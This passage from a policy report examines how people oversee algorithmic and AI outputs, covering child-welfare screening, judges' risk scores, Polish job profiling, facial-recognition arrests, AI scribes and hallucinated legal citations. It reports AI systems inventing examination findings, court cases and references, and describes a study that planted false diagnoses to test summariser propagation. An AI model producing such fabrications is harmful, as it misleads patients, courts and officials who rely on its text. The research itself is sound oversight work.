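In the laboratory and online experiments, participants made quick decisions about strangers using only the information the researchers gave them. They couldn't phone an applicant, look at shortlisting rates for men and women, ask the provider why a group scored badly or suspend the system. They rarely learned whether they had been right. These experiments are good evidence that advice changes people's choices, because the researchers controlled who saw which advice. But they reduce oversight to accepting or rejecting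 an answer, which is a small part of what the AI Act expects of a reviewer.

Experience alone doesn't make up for this. In the Joint Research Centre's sample, 44% of the professionals had worked in their field for more than five years and 55% often used decision support software, but neither kind of experience is training in how a particular system fails. Several months of feedback on real cases might teach a recruiter where a tool goes wrong, but none of these experiments lasted long enough to test this.

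None of these experiments varied the reviewer's authority to overrule the tool. A researcher could let some recruiters overrule it freely, require others to get a manager's approval, and compare the results for each group of applicants. In the Joint Research Centre's interviews, professionals asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI and were reluctant to go against their employer. A recruiter who sees the bias but expects trouble for correcting it may leave the ranking as it is, and an experiment can't detect this if its participants don't answer to a manager.

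## What happened where officials could overrule the system

When someone reports possible child abuse or neglect to the hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a worker decides whether the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses public records to predict whether the authorities will later remove the child from home or receive another report. It gives the prediction as a score from 1 to 20. If the score for removal is 18 or more, the screen labels the investigation "mandatory", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

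### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

A software fault then let researchers test how workers responded to incorrect scores. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros for parts of a family's history, so workers saw some scores that were too low and others that were too high. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions, using 11,802 reports from 2015 to 2017.

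The workers often caught cases that the system had scored too low, and most of the resulting investigations were worthwhile. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent for investigation almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. The investigators who visited these families opened a case for more than half of the first group but only 15% of the second.

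Workers had more trouble with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases labelled "mandatory" and 57% of those given that label by mistake, so they overruled 43% of the wrong labels and at most 34% of the right ones. If spotting wrong scores is treated as a detection task, workers' *d′* was about 0.8 for scores that were too low and nearer 0.3 for wrong "mandatory" labels. Neither is high, but overruling a correct score isn't always a mistake. A family with a long record can score 20 even when the caller describes nothing that counts as abuse.

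De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers did this well because they had other information. They knew what the caller had said, and they could open the county's records, where the family history was still correct. They had also learned the job before the tool was in use, and it is an open question whether people hired later would do as well.

None of this required a worker to realise the tool was broken. It displayed only the score, without the inputs or reasons behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers who saw the inputs might have discovered the fault, but might also have trusted them and stopped opening the records.

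### The racial gap with and without the workers

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) used the same county's data to study how the workers' decisions affected the difference between Black and white children. Some of their original figures were wrong because the data sometimes treated one child as several. The county sent a corrected dataset in April 2022, and *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats every calculation with it. The table uses the corrected figures and adds a stricter rule for comparison.

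| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 | 1.18 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 | 1.16 |
| Tool alone, all high-risk cases | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 | 1.36 |
| Tool alone, "mandatory" cases only | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 | 1.56 |

The main result is the difference between the second and third rows. If the county had investigated every high-risk case and no others, the gap would have been 17.9 points; with the workers deciding, it was 7.1. Part of that difference arises because the rule would have sent investigators to many more families. The stricter rule in the last row would produce a smaller gap, but Black children would be 56% more likely than white children to face an investigation. The workers' decisions were more even between Black and white children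 than the tool's would have been under either rule.

The first row makes the arrangement as a whole look less successful, because the gap was already 7.8 points before the county had a tool. The workers did act as a safeguard, but mainly by preventing the tool from widening that disparity.

It is unclear whether the workers gave up accuracy to do this. In the original paper, the tool alone was 4.5 points more accurate than workers using it, but with the corrected data it was 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion either way. They also question the measure of accuracy, because it is based on the outcomes the tool was built to predict, while the workers were trying to judge whether a child needed a visit now.

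### A randomised trial in Colorado

*Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) compared similar families with and without a score over the same period, which neither Allegheny study could do. The experiment ran in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022 and included 4,681 children. Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers reviewed the new reports and chose which families to investigate, about 30% of them. For a random set of families, they could also look up a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child would enter foster care within two years. The teams did not have to look at the score or act on a high one, but they wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

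Grimon and Mills measured the outcome with hospital records, which the teams did not have. Where the tool was available, children later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, and the share of children in the worst 1% of that index fell from 1.5% to about 0.6%. This evidence is good but not overwhelming. The index result only just meets the usual 5% significance level (p = 0.046), and the injury result just misses it. The researchers had registered the six components in advance, but not how they combined them.

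The surprising part is how the improvement came about. Teams with the tool did not investigate high-scoring children any more often than teams without it. They chose better among them. Consider the children with the top score of 20 whom a team decided not to investigate. Without the tool, these children's later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above the average, and with it only about 0.1. A decision to leave a child with a score of 20 alone is as close as this trial comes to an override, and when teams could see the score, those decisions were mostly safe ones. (This comparison rests on few children, with p = 0.07.)

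The tool had data on the family's history but not on the new report. When teams used the tool, their notes more often mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes, which suggests that having the history summarized freed them to think about the rest. Almost all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes.

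The trial provides only suggestive evidence about disparities. The gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income all shrank by half or more, but none of these changes is statistically distinguishable from zero. An earlier version of the paper reported that the changes were jointly highly significant, but that result came from an error in how the statistical software handled the test. Without the tool, Black children with below-median scores were 60 percentage points more likely to face an investigation than other children with similar scores. With the tool, the rates were about the same. However, only 170 Black children took part, and the smallest group in the comparison had 23, so the estimate could be far from the true effect.

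The law ruled out a trial in which the tool decided alone, so Grimon and Mills simulated one. Investigating the 30% of children with the highest scores would have led to significantly more investigations of Hispanic and low-income children than human teams made without the tool, with no sign that it would have reduced harm to them more. Teams with the tool did slightly better on children's health than the tool alone, even under assumptions that favoured the tool, but the difference was within the margin of error.

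### Judges in Kentucky and Virginia

Judges have more authority to disregard a score than almost any other official, so their record is a useful check on the child-welfare results. Kentucky has scored defendants awaiting trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed. In 2011, it became one of the first states to require judges to use a risk assessment before trial, according to The Intercept (2020). The recommendation for defendants with low or moderate risk became release without money bail.

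Lawmakers wanted fewer people in jail, but judges' decisions prevented most of the expected increase in releases. The release rate for these defendants rose by 4 percentage points, from 63% to 67%. The American Constitution Society (2018) calculates that it would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendation.

In the working paper *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, Albright (2019) found that the racial gap widened after the change. De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise two reasons: judges overruled the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores, and judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often.

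The second reason can widen a gap even if every judge treats white and Black defendants alike. Suppose one county has 900 white and 100 Black defendants, and its judges follow the lenient recommendation 80% of the time. Another has 500 of each, and its judges follow the recommendation 50% of the time. Across both counties, 69% of white defendants and 55% of Black defendants benefit, a gap that would not show up in an audit of any single judge.

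Albright has since studied why a recommendation changes decisions when the judge already has the score. One possible reason is that judges are blamed less for a public mistake, such as releasing someone who then commits a violent crime, if an official tool recommended the decision. Judges became more lenient in cases that just qualified for the lenient recommendation, which fits this explanation. If it is right, the formal right to overrule a tool doesn't give reviewers full authority over a decision, because a reviewer who departs from the advice takes the blame alone.

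Virginia gave judges risk scores at sentencing, based on factors such as age, employment, the offence and earlier convictions. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that defendants with higher scores then received longer sentences and those with lower scores received shorter ones. It found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. The published version (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) again reports no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration.

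Age explains part of this. Young people reoffend more, so youth raises the risk score, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. They were therefore systematically more lenient with young defendants than the scores implied. An auditor would be wrong to count those overrides as errors, since a judge has to weigh culpability as well as risk.

 

After courts began using the scores, some judges imposed harsher sentences on Black defendants. Judges' discretion let them be lenient with young defendants, but it also let them apply the tool unevenly.

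### Polish job centres

In Poland, officials rarely used their power to overrule the system. From 2014, job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles using a points system based on 24 items, eight from the registration file and the rest from an interview. People in the third profile, about a third of the unemployed, lost access to most forms of help. Counsellors could change a person's profile, and Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that about half of them did so at least once. But counsellors changed only 0.58% of all profiles.

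A low rate of changes does not prove that counsellors trusted the tool too much, since a very good tool would need few changes. But Poland's Supreme Audit Office found this one ineffective and potentially discriminatory, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. The scoring rules treated women differently from men, and single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to end up in the third profile. Counsellors made too few changes to have corrected much of this.

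Counsellors faced several obstacles to changing a profile. They had to type a justification, and an on-screen warning said that the system recorded every change. They also had little time. In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people per counsellor, and that December the average interview took 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per question. According to AlgorithmWatch, staff also feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

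Counsellors could also influence the result by choosing which of the fixed answers to tick, which the log did not record. The list of reasons for not finding work did not include homelessness, so one counsellor ticked "too much competition" if the problem was the lack of an address, and a lack of job-seeking skills if it was hygiene. Some made sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the scoring produced. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) describes others who adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person wanted. An override rate of 0.58% therefore understates how much counsellors shaped the results. They gave no written reasons for these choices, and unemployed people had no right to appeal them.

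*How Context Matters* (2025), a later study of the same system, groups the limits on oversight into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. This usefully corrects the psychological explanations, because a counsellor with no automation bias would still have had only five minutes. The government abolished the system in 2019, after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against its legal basis.

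### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Officials did much of the damage in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal without the algorithm that people often blame. From 2013, the tax administration used a risk model to select benefit claims for manual checks, and the model treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials who checked these claims received no explanation of why a score was high. They could look for mistakes in a family's paperwork, but they could not see that nationality had contributed to the family's selection.

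People, rather than the system, set the policy that followed. Officials demanded that parents repay a full year's benefit or more over small errors, such as a missing signature or an unpaid part of the fee, and for years the courts accepted this reading of the law. Some of the best-known cases began with officials suspecting a childminding agency of fraud, rather than with a score. They stopped the benefits of all the parents who used the agency.

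Removing nationality from the model would have been right and would have changed which families the officials checked, but they could still have ruined a family over a signature. The manual check also made the bias harder to see, because officials who search one group's files more often will find more errors there, even if every group makes the same number.

### Wrongful arrests after facial recognition

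The AI Act requires two people to separately confirm a biometric match, a safeguard that depends on the second person catching what the first one missed. Arrests in Detroit show how that can fail. In January 2020 the police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. A facial recognition search had matched a blurry still from the shop's camera to his old driving licence photo. A detective then put that photo in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor, who picked out Williams. She had not witnessed the theft and had only watched the same video.

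Several people had by then confirmed the match, but they had all judged the same resemblance. Facial recognition software searches a large collection of photos for the face most like the one in the picture, so even a wrong match will usually look like the suspect. If two checkers each accept 30% of wrong matches and their mistakes are independent, both will accept only 9%. But the figure stays close to 30% if the same likeness fools both of them, even when they work separately.

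An eyewitness doesn't reliably catch a false match either. In 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking after the victim picked her photo from a line-up built around a facial recognition match. Her pregnancy should have ruled her out, since nobody had described a pregnant suspect. In a 2024 settlement with Williams, the police agreed not to arrest anyone based on a line-up that directly follows a facial recognition search unless they have other evidence. That rule is better than having another person check the match, because it requires a different kind of evidence, such as where the suspect was at the time.

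### Information, time, authority and feedback

Independent information best distinguishes the useful overrides from the useless ones. Child-welfare workers had information from the call, which the tools did not use, and could open the records behind the score. The contractor in Detroit had only the picture that had led to the software's error. Information isn't sufficient, though. Judges knew a good deal about the defendants, and their overrides still widened a racial gap.

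Time mattered too, but perhaps less than expected. About three quarters of the Colorado discussions took less than 15 minutes, which was enough for a team with a summary of the family's history. A Polish counsellor who also had to conduct the interview needed more than five minutes.

The evidence on how authority affects overrides is harder to interpret. Allegheny's workers needed a supervisor's approval to overrule the highest scores and still did so in about a third of cases, while in Poland having to type a reason and have it logged discouraged almost everyone. The difference is probably due to what staff expected to happen after an override. A supervisor who regularly approves sensible overrides is a smaller obstacle than a record that may later be used against the person who made them. Judges had plenty of authority to overrule the system but no common standard for using it.

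Of the conditions, feedback has the least evidence behind it, mainly because hardly any officials received it. Judges hear about released defendants who commit another crime but never learn which jailed defendants would have stayed out of trouble, so they learn caution more than accuracy. Hotline workers similarly lack feedback on the families they leave alone. In Colorado, the benefit was about the same in each of the first three quarters of the trial, so there is no sign that teams improved with practice.

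These comparisons can't establish causes. The cases differ in country, task and decade, and the only randomised trial varied whether workers could see the score, not whether they could overrule it. The tools are also old. The current version of Grimon and Mills's paper is from 2026, but their trial ended in early 2022, and the tool was a form of regression that produced a single number. Workers in both child-welfare studies could compare the score with an account of the case that no AI system had written. If a language model also summarised the call and the family's records, a worker would have to check the originals to get any independent information.

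## Checking AI-written text in medicine, courts and public offices

A false statement in AI-written text can pass from one professional to the next, and each usually has less to check it against than the one before.

### How an invented examination enters a patient's record

AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham et al., 2026) reports that two of the three commercial scribes audited described physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations, where nobody could have examined the patient.

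Suppose a patient phones about stomach pain and mentions that pressing on the stomach doesn't hurt. An AI scribe writes "abdomen soft, non-tender" under the examination findings. Right after the call, the doctor can easily catch this error because they know that no examination took place. Checking the whole note against the transcript takes longer. A ten-minute conversation might fill 1,500 words, which take about six minutes to read, so a doctor with 25 consultations a day would need two and a half hours to read all the transcripts. Many doctors will rely on memory instead, which works better right after the call than at the end of the day.

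A doctor who signs an AI-written note of a phone call adopts any false finding in it as their own. A hospital doctor who reads the note a week later didn't hear the call and may have no recording. They could phone the patient or repeat the examination, but a routine finding signed by a colleague gives them no reason to. If they trust it, they may postpone a scan the patient needs.

The hospital may then have another AI system summarise the record. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested this step on records from 300 hospital admissions. They had one language model edit an existing note to suggest, as an open possibility, a diagnosis that the record did not support. Another model then summarised the hospital stay. With the main summarising model, the planted diagnosis appeared in about 25% of summaries if it commonly occurs alongside the patient's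 main illness, and in 16% if it does not. Rates for five other models ranged from 2.5% to 31%.

The summaries almost always presented the diagnosis as possible, not confirmed. Standard quality scores hardly changed, so a hospital that monitored only those scores would have missed the errors. A doctor on the research team reviewed 24 cases and considered only 14 of the planted diagnoses unsupported. Seven of those 14 reached the summary, and the doctor thought five would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. The study used artificial errors and fairly small models, so its percentages may not hold for the systems hospitals use. It does show that a later summary can repeat an error without anyone having confirmed it. A reviewer would have to search the whole record to trace the diagnosis to its origin.

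### Why checking takes so long

Fluent AI-written text lacks the visible signs of haste, such as half-finished sentences, that often accompany a colleague's mistakes. The reviewer therefore has to check every sentence equally or guess which ones matter.

Finding the evidence also takes time. *MedFabric* (2026) explains that many tests of automatic detectors for invented medical statements give the detector the exact passage that settles the question. In practice, someone has to find that passage first, and the search often returns the wrong one. A lawyer who receives a quotation without a page number, or a doctor who reads "previous scan normal" without a date, has the same difficulty.

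Even when few sentences contain errors, a long document is more likely to include at least one. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians examined 12,999 sentences from AI-written clinical notes. They found invented content in 1.47% of the sentences and judged 44% of these cases serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment. If errors occurred independently, a 40-sentence note would have a 45% chance of containing at least one. A reviewer would read about 67 sound sentences for every invented one, and roughly 150 for every serious one, which makes it hard to stay alert.

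Staff also spend time checking AI drafts that nobody uses. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the system logs of 75 health professionals in New York, who used 19.4% of the AI's draft replies to patients. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that received no response, so staff had extra text to review without a matching benefit. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors, and warns that correcting drafts can take up doctors' time.

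### What doctors did with wrong drafts

Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary-care doctors to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained serious errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one draft had a misspelt medicine name and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses when a child had symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening emergency.

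The 20 doctors in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* missed, on average, two thirds of the faulty AI-generated drafts. Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 doctors, and only one doctor corrected all four.

Between seven and nine doctors sent each faulty draft without any changes. At least four others must have edited each draft but left the error in. They may have added a friendlier greeting or shortened a paragraph. A clinic therefore can't treat edits as proof that a doctor checked the draft for errors.

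Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts, and they had some reason to, since 14 of the 18 had no serious error. The doctors were also answering fictitious patients, and might have noticed errors more quickly in drafts to patients they knew. But the other four drafts, nearly a quarter, did have serious errors, and doctors who see errors less often than this have even less reason to look for them.

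*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial of how wrong AI advice affects doctors' diagnoses. The 44 participants, all doctors in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult or ignore advice from GPT-4o. Half received the model's original advice. The other half received advice into which the researchers had deliberately inserted errors on three of the cases.

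Assessors scored the accuracy of the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors averaged 84.9% with the original advice and 73.3% with the altered advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the whole loss came from the three cases with altered advice, accuracy on those cases fell by about 28 points. No group worked without AI, so the trial measured the harm from wrong advice but didn't test whether these doctors would have done better without the model. It also used an older model and made half of the advice wrong, far more than a hospital would accept.

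### Why omissions are hard to find

A recruiter can verify an employment gap by checking one set of dates, but to find an omission they have to compare the entire CV with the summary, which takes up most of the time the summary was supposed to save.

AI checkers have particular trouble with omissions. Fox and colleagues, who work for a company that evaluates AI systems, had several versions of a checker score notes against consultation transcripts. Some notes were complete, some lacked a fact and some contained an added or altered one. The checkers scored the correct version of a note above the faulty one in 79% to 94% of cases when a fact had been added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing. Guessing would give 50%, with ties counted as half. Fox and colleagues explain that a checker can compare a false sentence with the transcript, but an omission leaves no sentence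 to compare.

It is less clear that doctors share this weakness. Fox and colleagues point out that the doctors in Biro's experiment caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. With four errors and 20 doctors, the experiment couldn't have detected a small difference. Those doctors also had the patient's short message in front of them. A reviewer with a hundred pages of hospital records would find it much harder to see what was missing.

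Competent people also disagree about what a summary should contain. For *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians each reviewed the ten most likely omissions that a tool had found in each of 25 AI-written hospital summaries. At least one clinician considered 141 of the 250 omissions important, but both clinicians did so for only 71. Even when a tool flags a possible omission, reviewers have to decide whether the missing fact belongs in the summary.

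### Invented cases in court

Opposing lawyers and the judge have a reason to check court filings. The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. Charlotin recounts in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for legal research in 2023 and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the other side and the court questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

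The lawyers asked the same system that had made the mistake for copies of the cases, so their request wasn't an independent check. A search of a court database would have shown within a few minutes that the cases weren't there.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, has since collected court decisions about such filings. The total was about 712 at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). It had reached 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

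Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed the 1,492 American entries on 12 October 2026:

| American entries | Number |
|---|---|
| People representing themselves | 885 |
| Lawyers | 587 |
| Lawyers' entries with a professional sanction | 116 |
| Lawyers' entries with a fine or fee award | 158 |
| Median fine or fee award | $3,000 |
| Largest fine or fee award | $110,204 |

Most of the people who filed invented material had no lawyer. They are also the least able to check it, since they may not know where to look up a case or how to read one. Lawyers have less excuse for not checking, yet the database had 361 American entries involving lawyers for 2026 by mid-October, up from 207 for all of 2025.

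The overall number of new cases has started to fall. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the fall mainly to better AI models and does not regard invented citations as a major problem. He may be right that they are rare compared with all court filings, but nobody knows how many filings contain AI-written text. The database also includes only errors that a court noticed and discussed, and a misdescribed real case is easier to overlook than an invented one.

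That difference affects how much work checking takes. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes mistakes ranging from fake cases to arguments that subtly hurt the client. A lawyer can confirm that a case exists by searching for it, but has to read the decision to find out whether it supports the argument, and has to understand the whole dispute to see that the argument harms the client. *Handling Hallucinations* (UNC Law Library, 2026) quotes a new American court rule that covers the first two checks by requiring verification that the authorities in a filing "exist and are accurately cited".

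In *State v. Smith*, decided on 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a brief for a criminal appeal. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that the lawyer admitted she had not checked enough, but denied that generative AI had written the section. The court did not establish where the citations had come from, and did not need to, because a lawyer has to verify citations whether or not AI was involved. The judges referred her to the court's disciplinary counsel and removed the citations and the arguments that relied on them from the brief, so the client lost part of the appeal because of a mistake they could hardly have caught.

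This rule is sensible because it puts the duty on the person who can check most easily. A lawyer who skips a five-minute search leaves the other side and the judge to do it, and American judges have complained that fake citations distract them from the dispute. The rule also avoids an argument about which tools are safe. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found specialised legal research tools gave false or misleading answers 17% to 33% of the time, even though they looked up real documents first.

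### Errors in government reports and prosecutions

In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte delivered a report to Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations for about A$440,000. It reviewed the computer system that penalizes unemployed people who miss their obligations. After the department published the report, Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that didn't exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. That October, the Associated Press reported that one reference credited a law professor with a book that, judging by its title, seemed to be outside her field.

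Deloitte disclosed only in the corrected report that it had used a version of GPT-4o. The firm agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said that the report's findings and recommendations had not changed.

The errors had got past both Deloitte's review and the department. Rudge caught them because he knew the field well enough to find a title implausible. A civil servant without that knowledge would have had to look up every reference, but could have done so in a day or two. The department's assurance that the recommendations still stood is harder to assess, because even after false references are replaced with real ones, a reader can't easily tell whether the writer reached the conclusion from evidence or added the evidence afterwards.

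Prosecutors can make the same mistake without opening a chatbot. In 2026 a senior lawyer for the Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes crimes in England and Wales, cited a nonexistent precedent in the High Court. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes the *Guardian*'s report that the citation apparently came from an AI-generated answer to an internet search. Two senior judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory". A rule that staff must open the original judgment before citing it would have prevented the error. A ban on chatbots would not have, because search engines now place AI-written answers above their ordinary results.

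Research papers, which officials and experts often rely on, have a similar problem on a larger scale. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references from 2025 alone were invented. Journals and preprint sites caught only a fraction of them. An official who looks up a claim may therefore find a published paper that supports it with a source that doesn't exist.

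The invented references also gave extra credit to men and to already prominent scholars. A person who corrected each reference separately would fix the falsehoods but probably not notice this bias.

### True sentences and a slanted summary

A summary can be biased even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose two job applicants, a man and a woman, have both had a promotion and a career break of the same length. An AI hiring tool includes only the promotion in the man's summary and only the break in the woman's. A recruiter who checks each sentence against the CVs will find no errors but still get a worse impression of the woman.

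A case from England shows how strongly instructions can affect the selection. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), which summarises *Guardian* reporting, describes a police officer investigating a serious assault. The officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of a mother's interviews and asked for a victim's statement that would "achieve the highest sentence" and make a judge weep. The Court of Appeal rejected the offender's challenge to his four-year sentence, but the judges said no police officer should ever write a witness statement like this.

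Comparing that statement with the transcript would not have been enough, because the officer had asked the model to choose and phrase the material for its effect on sentencing. Even if every line had a basis in the interviews, the judge needed to know what the mother had wanted to say, and only the mother could confirm that.

Most slanted summaries come without such a revealing instruction. In a 2024 pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 doctors used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and formally evaluated 356 of them, checking for bias as one of four types of error. Doctors can catch an offensive phrase or an unfounded remark about a patient this way. They are much less likely to notice if the scribe leaves out women's pain more often than men's, because each doctor judges one note at a time.

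A provider could check for that kind of slant fairly easily by having the system summarise matched CVs or consultations and counting which facts the summaries keep. A recruiter with one real applicant can only read the full CV and ask whether they would have picked out the same facts.

### How often current models state falsehoods

Error rates differ widely, even among the best models. The firm Artificial Analysis tests models' factual knowledge with AA-Omniscience. The test's "hallucination rate" is how often a model guesses wrongly when it can't answer a question correctly. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, published a month earlier, reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

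These figures are the share of questions a model answers wrongly instead of declining, out of those it doesn't answer correctly. Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. Of the other 40, a model with a rate of 59% would answer about 24 wrongly and decline the rest, while a model with a rate of 4% would answer only one or two wrongly. For a professional who can't check everything, a model that declines when it can't answer correctly may be more useful than one that gets slightly more answers right.

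In the test, models answer from memory. A scribe works from the whole conversation, which should make its task easier, but errors are still common. Fox and colleagues report an audit of three commercial scribes, published at the same time as their study of AI checkers. The scribes wrote 565 notes on the same 142 consultations, and 31.3% of the notes had at least one verified failure. Missing or wrong information about allergies and medicines was the most common kind of failure. The figure falls to 24.8% when invented identity details and dates are excluded, since a real patient record would have supplied them. AI models did most of the verification, so these numbers depend partly on the models' judgement.

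Clinicians' notes contain errors too. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public research collections with the transcripts and found important discrepancies in every note, averaging about 7 per note in one collection and 11 in the other. Their standard was strict, since a good note can leave out much of a conversation. Still, a hospital that compares its AI scribe with a perfect note will underestimate what the scribe contributes.

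Shorter documents with a fixed purpose can be more accurate. *Quality assessment of large language model–generated prior authorization letters in nephrology* tested 29 letters in which ChatGPT-5 asked insurers to approve kidney treatments. Only one contained a false statement, a reference to a trial of an unrelated drug, but six had incorrect diagnosis codes. A doctor who read only the prose could have missed a wrong code, and the insurer could then have refused the treatment.

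### Which of these uses the AI Act covers

The AI Act's oversight duties would apply to only some of this work. Medical software is high-risk if it is a medical device that needs a third-party assessment. Software that suggests diagnoses usually needs one, while software that only records a conversation is often not a medical device. AI scribes fall between the two, and a scribe would not become high-risk because it recorded an examination that never took place.

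The Act's oversight rules would not have applied to the lawyers in *Mata* even in an EU country, because Annex III covers research tools for judges but not for a party's lawyers. Judges and professional bodies could still have punished them. A lawyer's research arguably needs the Act less than a judge's does, because an opponent has a strong incentive to look for mistakes in it, while nobody has the same incentive to check a judge's draft before it becomes a judgment.

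In public offices, whether a system is high-risk depends mostly on the decision its text feeds into. A program that summarises a claimant's file is high-risk if the summary materially influences whether that person receives a public benefit. Neither a consultant's report about the benefits system nor an official's internet search is a listed use, even though the report may affect far more people. If an office publishes AI-written text to inform the public, the transparency rules in Article 50 may apply, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

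## Human review before AI-written text is published

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the AI Act has required organisations that use AI to generate or alter text informing the public on matters of public interest to disclose this. They don't have to disclose it if the text has had human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility, which means ultimate legal responsibility for publishing it. The rule applies whether or not the AI system is high-risk, so it covers newsrooms and public offices to which Article 14 doesn't apply.

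### Which texts and recordings the rule covers

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, explain how the Commission interprets the rule but are not binding. A text counts as published if a fairly large, open-ended group of people can read it, even behind a paywall. Matters of public interest include politics, public services, health, consumer safety and any economic, scientific or cultural development that people may debate. The rule therefore covers an AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision, and a storm warning that a weather service posts on social media.

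It does not cover fantasy novels, most advertising copy, a consultant's advice to a client, or a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the person who asked for it. The last exclusion leaves a large gap in protection against false information, because no editor sees such a summary before the reader does.

A separate rule covers deepfakes, which are AI-generated or altered images, recordings or videos that resemble real people, places or events and would wrongly seem authentic or truthful. An organisation that makes one must disclose that it is AI-generated or altered, even if a person has reviewed it, except for some uses in law enforcement. In a clearly artistic or satirical work, the notice can be discreet enough not to spoil the work.

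A newspaper might use an AI system to draft a news bulletin, have an editor check it, and play it on its podcast in a clone of the presenter's voice. The script needs no label if the newspaper takes responsibility for it, but the recording needs one even though an editor checked the text, because listeners would otherwise think the presenter had spoken.

### What counts as review

The European Commission's guidelines describe human review as a deliberate examination of a text's substance by people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. Editorial control means that a responsible editor can, in practice, approve, change or reject the text on grounds of substance. Both include fact-checking. Spell-checking, automated review and quick approval without engaging with the content do not count, nor does merely having an editorial policy.

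| AI-generated or altered text | Label needed? |
|---|---|
| Newspaper article under the editor-in-chief's control, with the publisher responsible | No |
| Academic blog post after internal peer review, with the research centre responsible | No |
| Public safety warning that an official approved before release, with the agency responsible | No |
| Translation of a human-written article, after a person reviewed the translation | No |
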